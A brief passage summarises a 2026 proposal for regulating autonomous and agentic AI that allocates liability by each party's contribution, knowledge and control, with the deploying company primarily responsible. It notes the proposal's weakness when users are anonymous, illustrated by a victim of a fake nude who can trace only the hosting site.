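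*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while the regulated company that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. The proposal is meant for supervised businesses and works less well when the user is anonymous. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself online may never learn who made it, though she can usually find out which site hosts the model.
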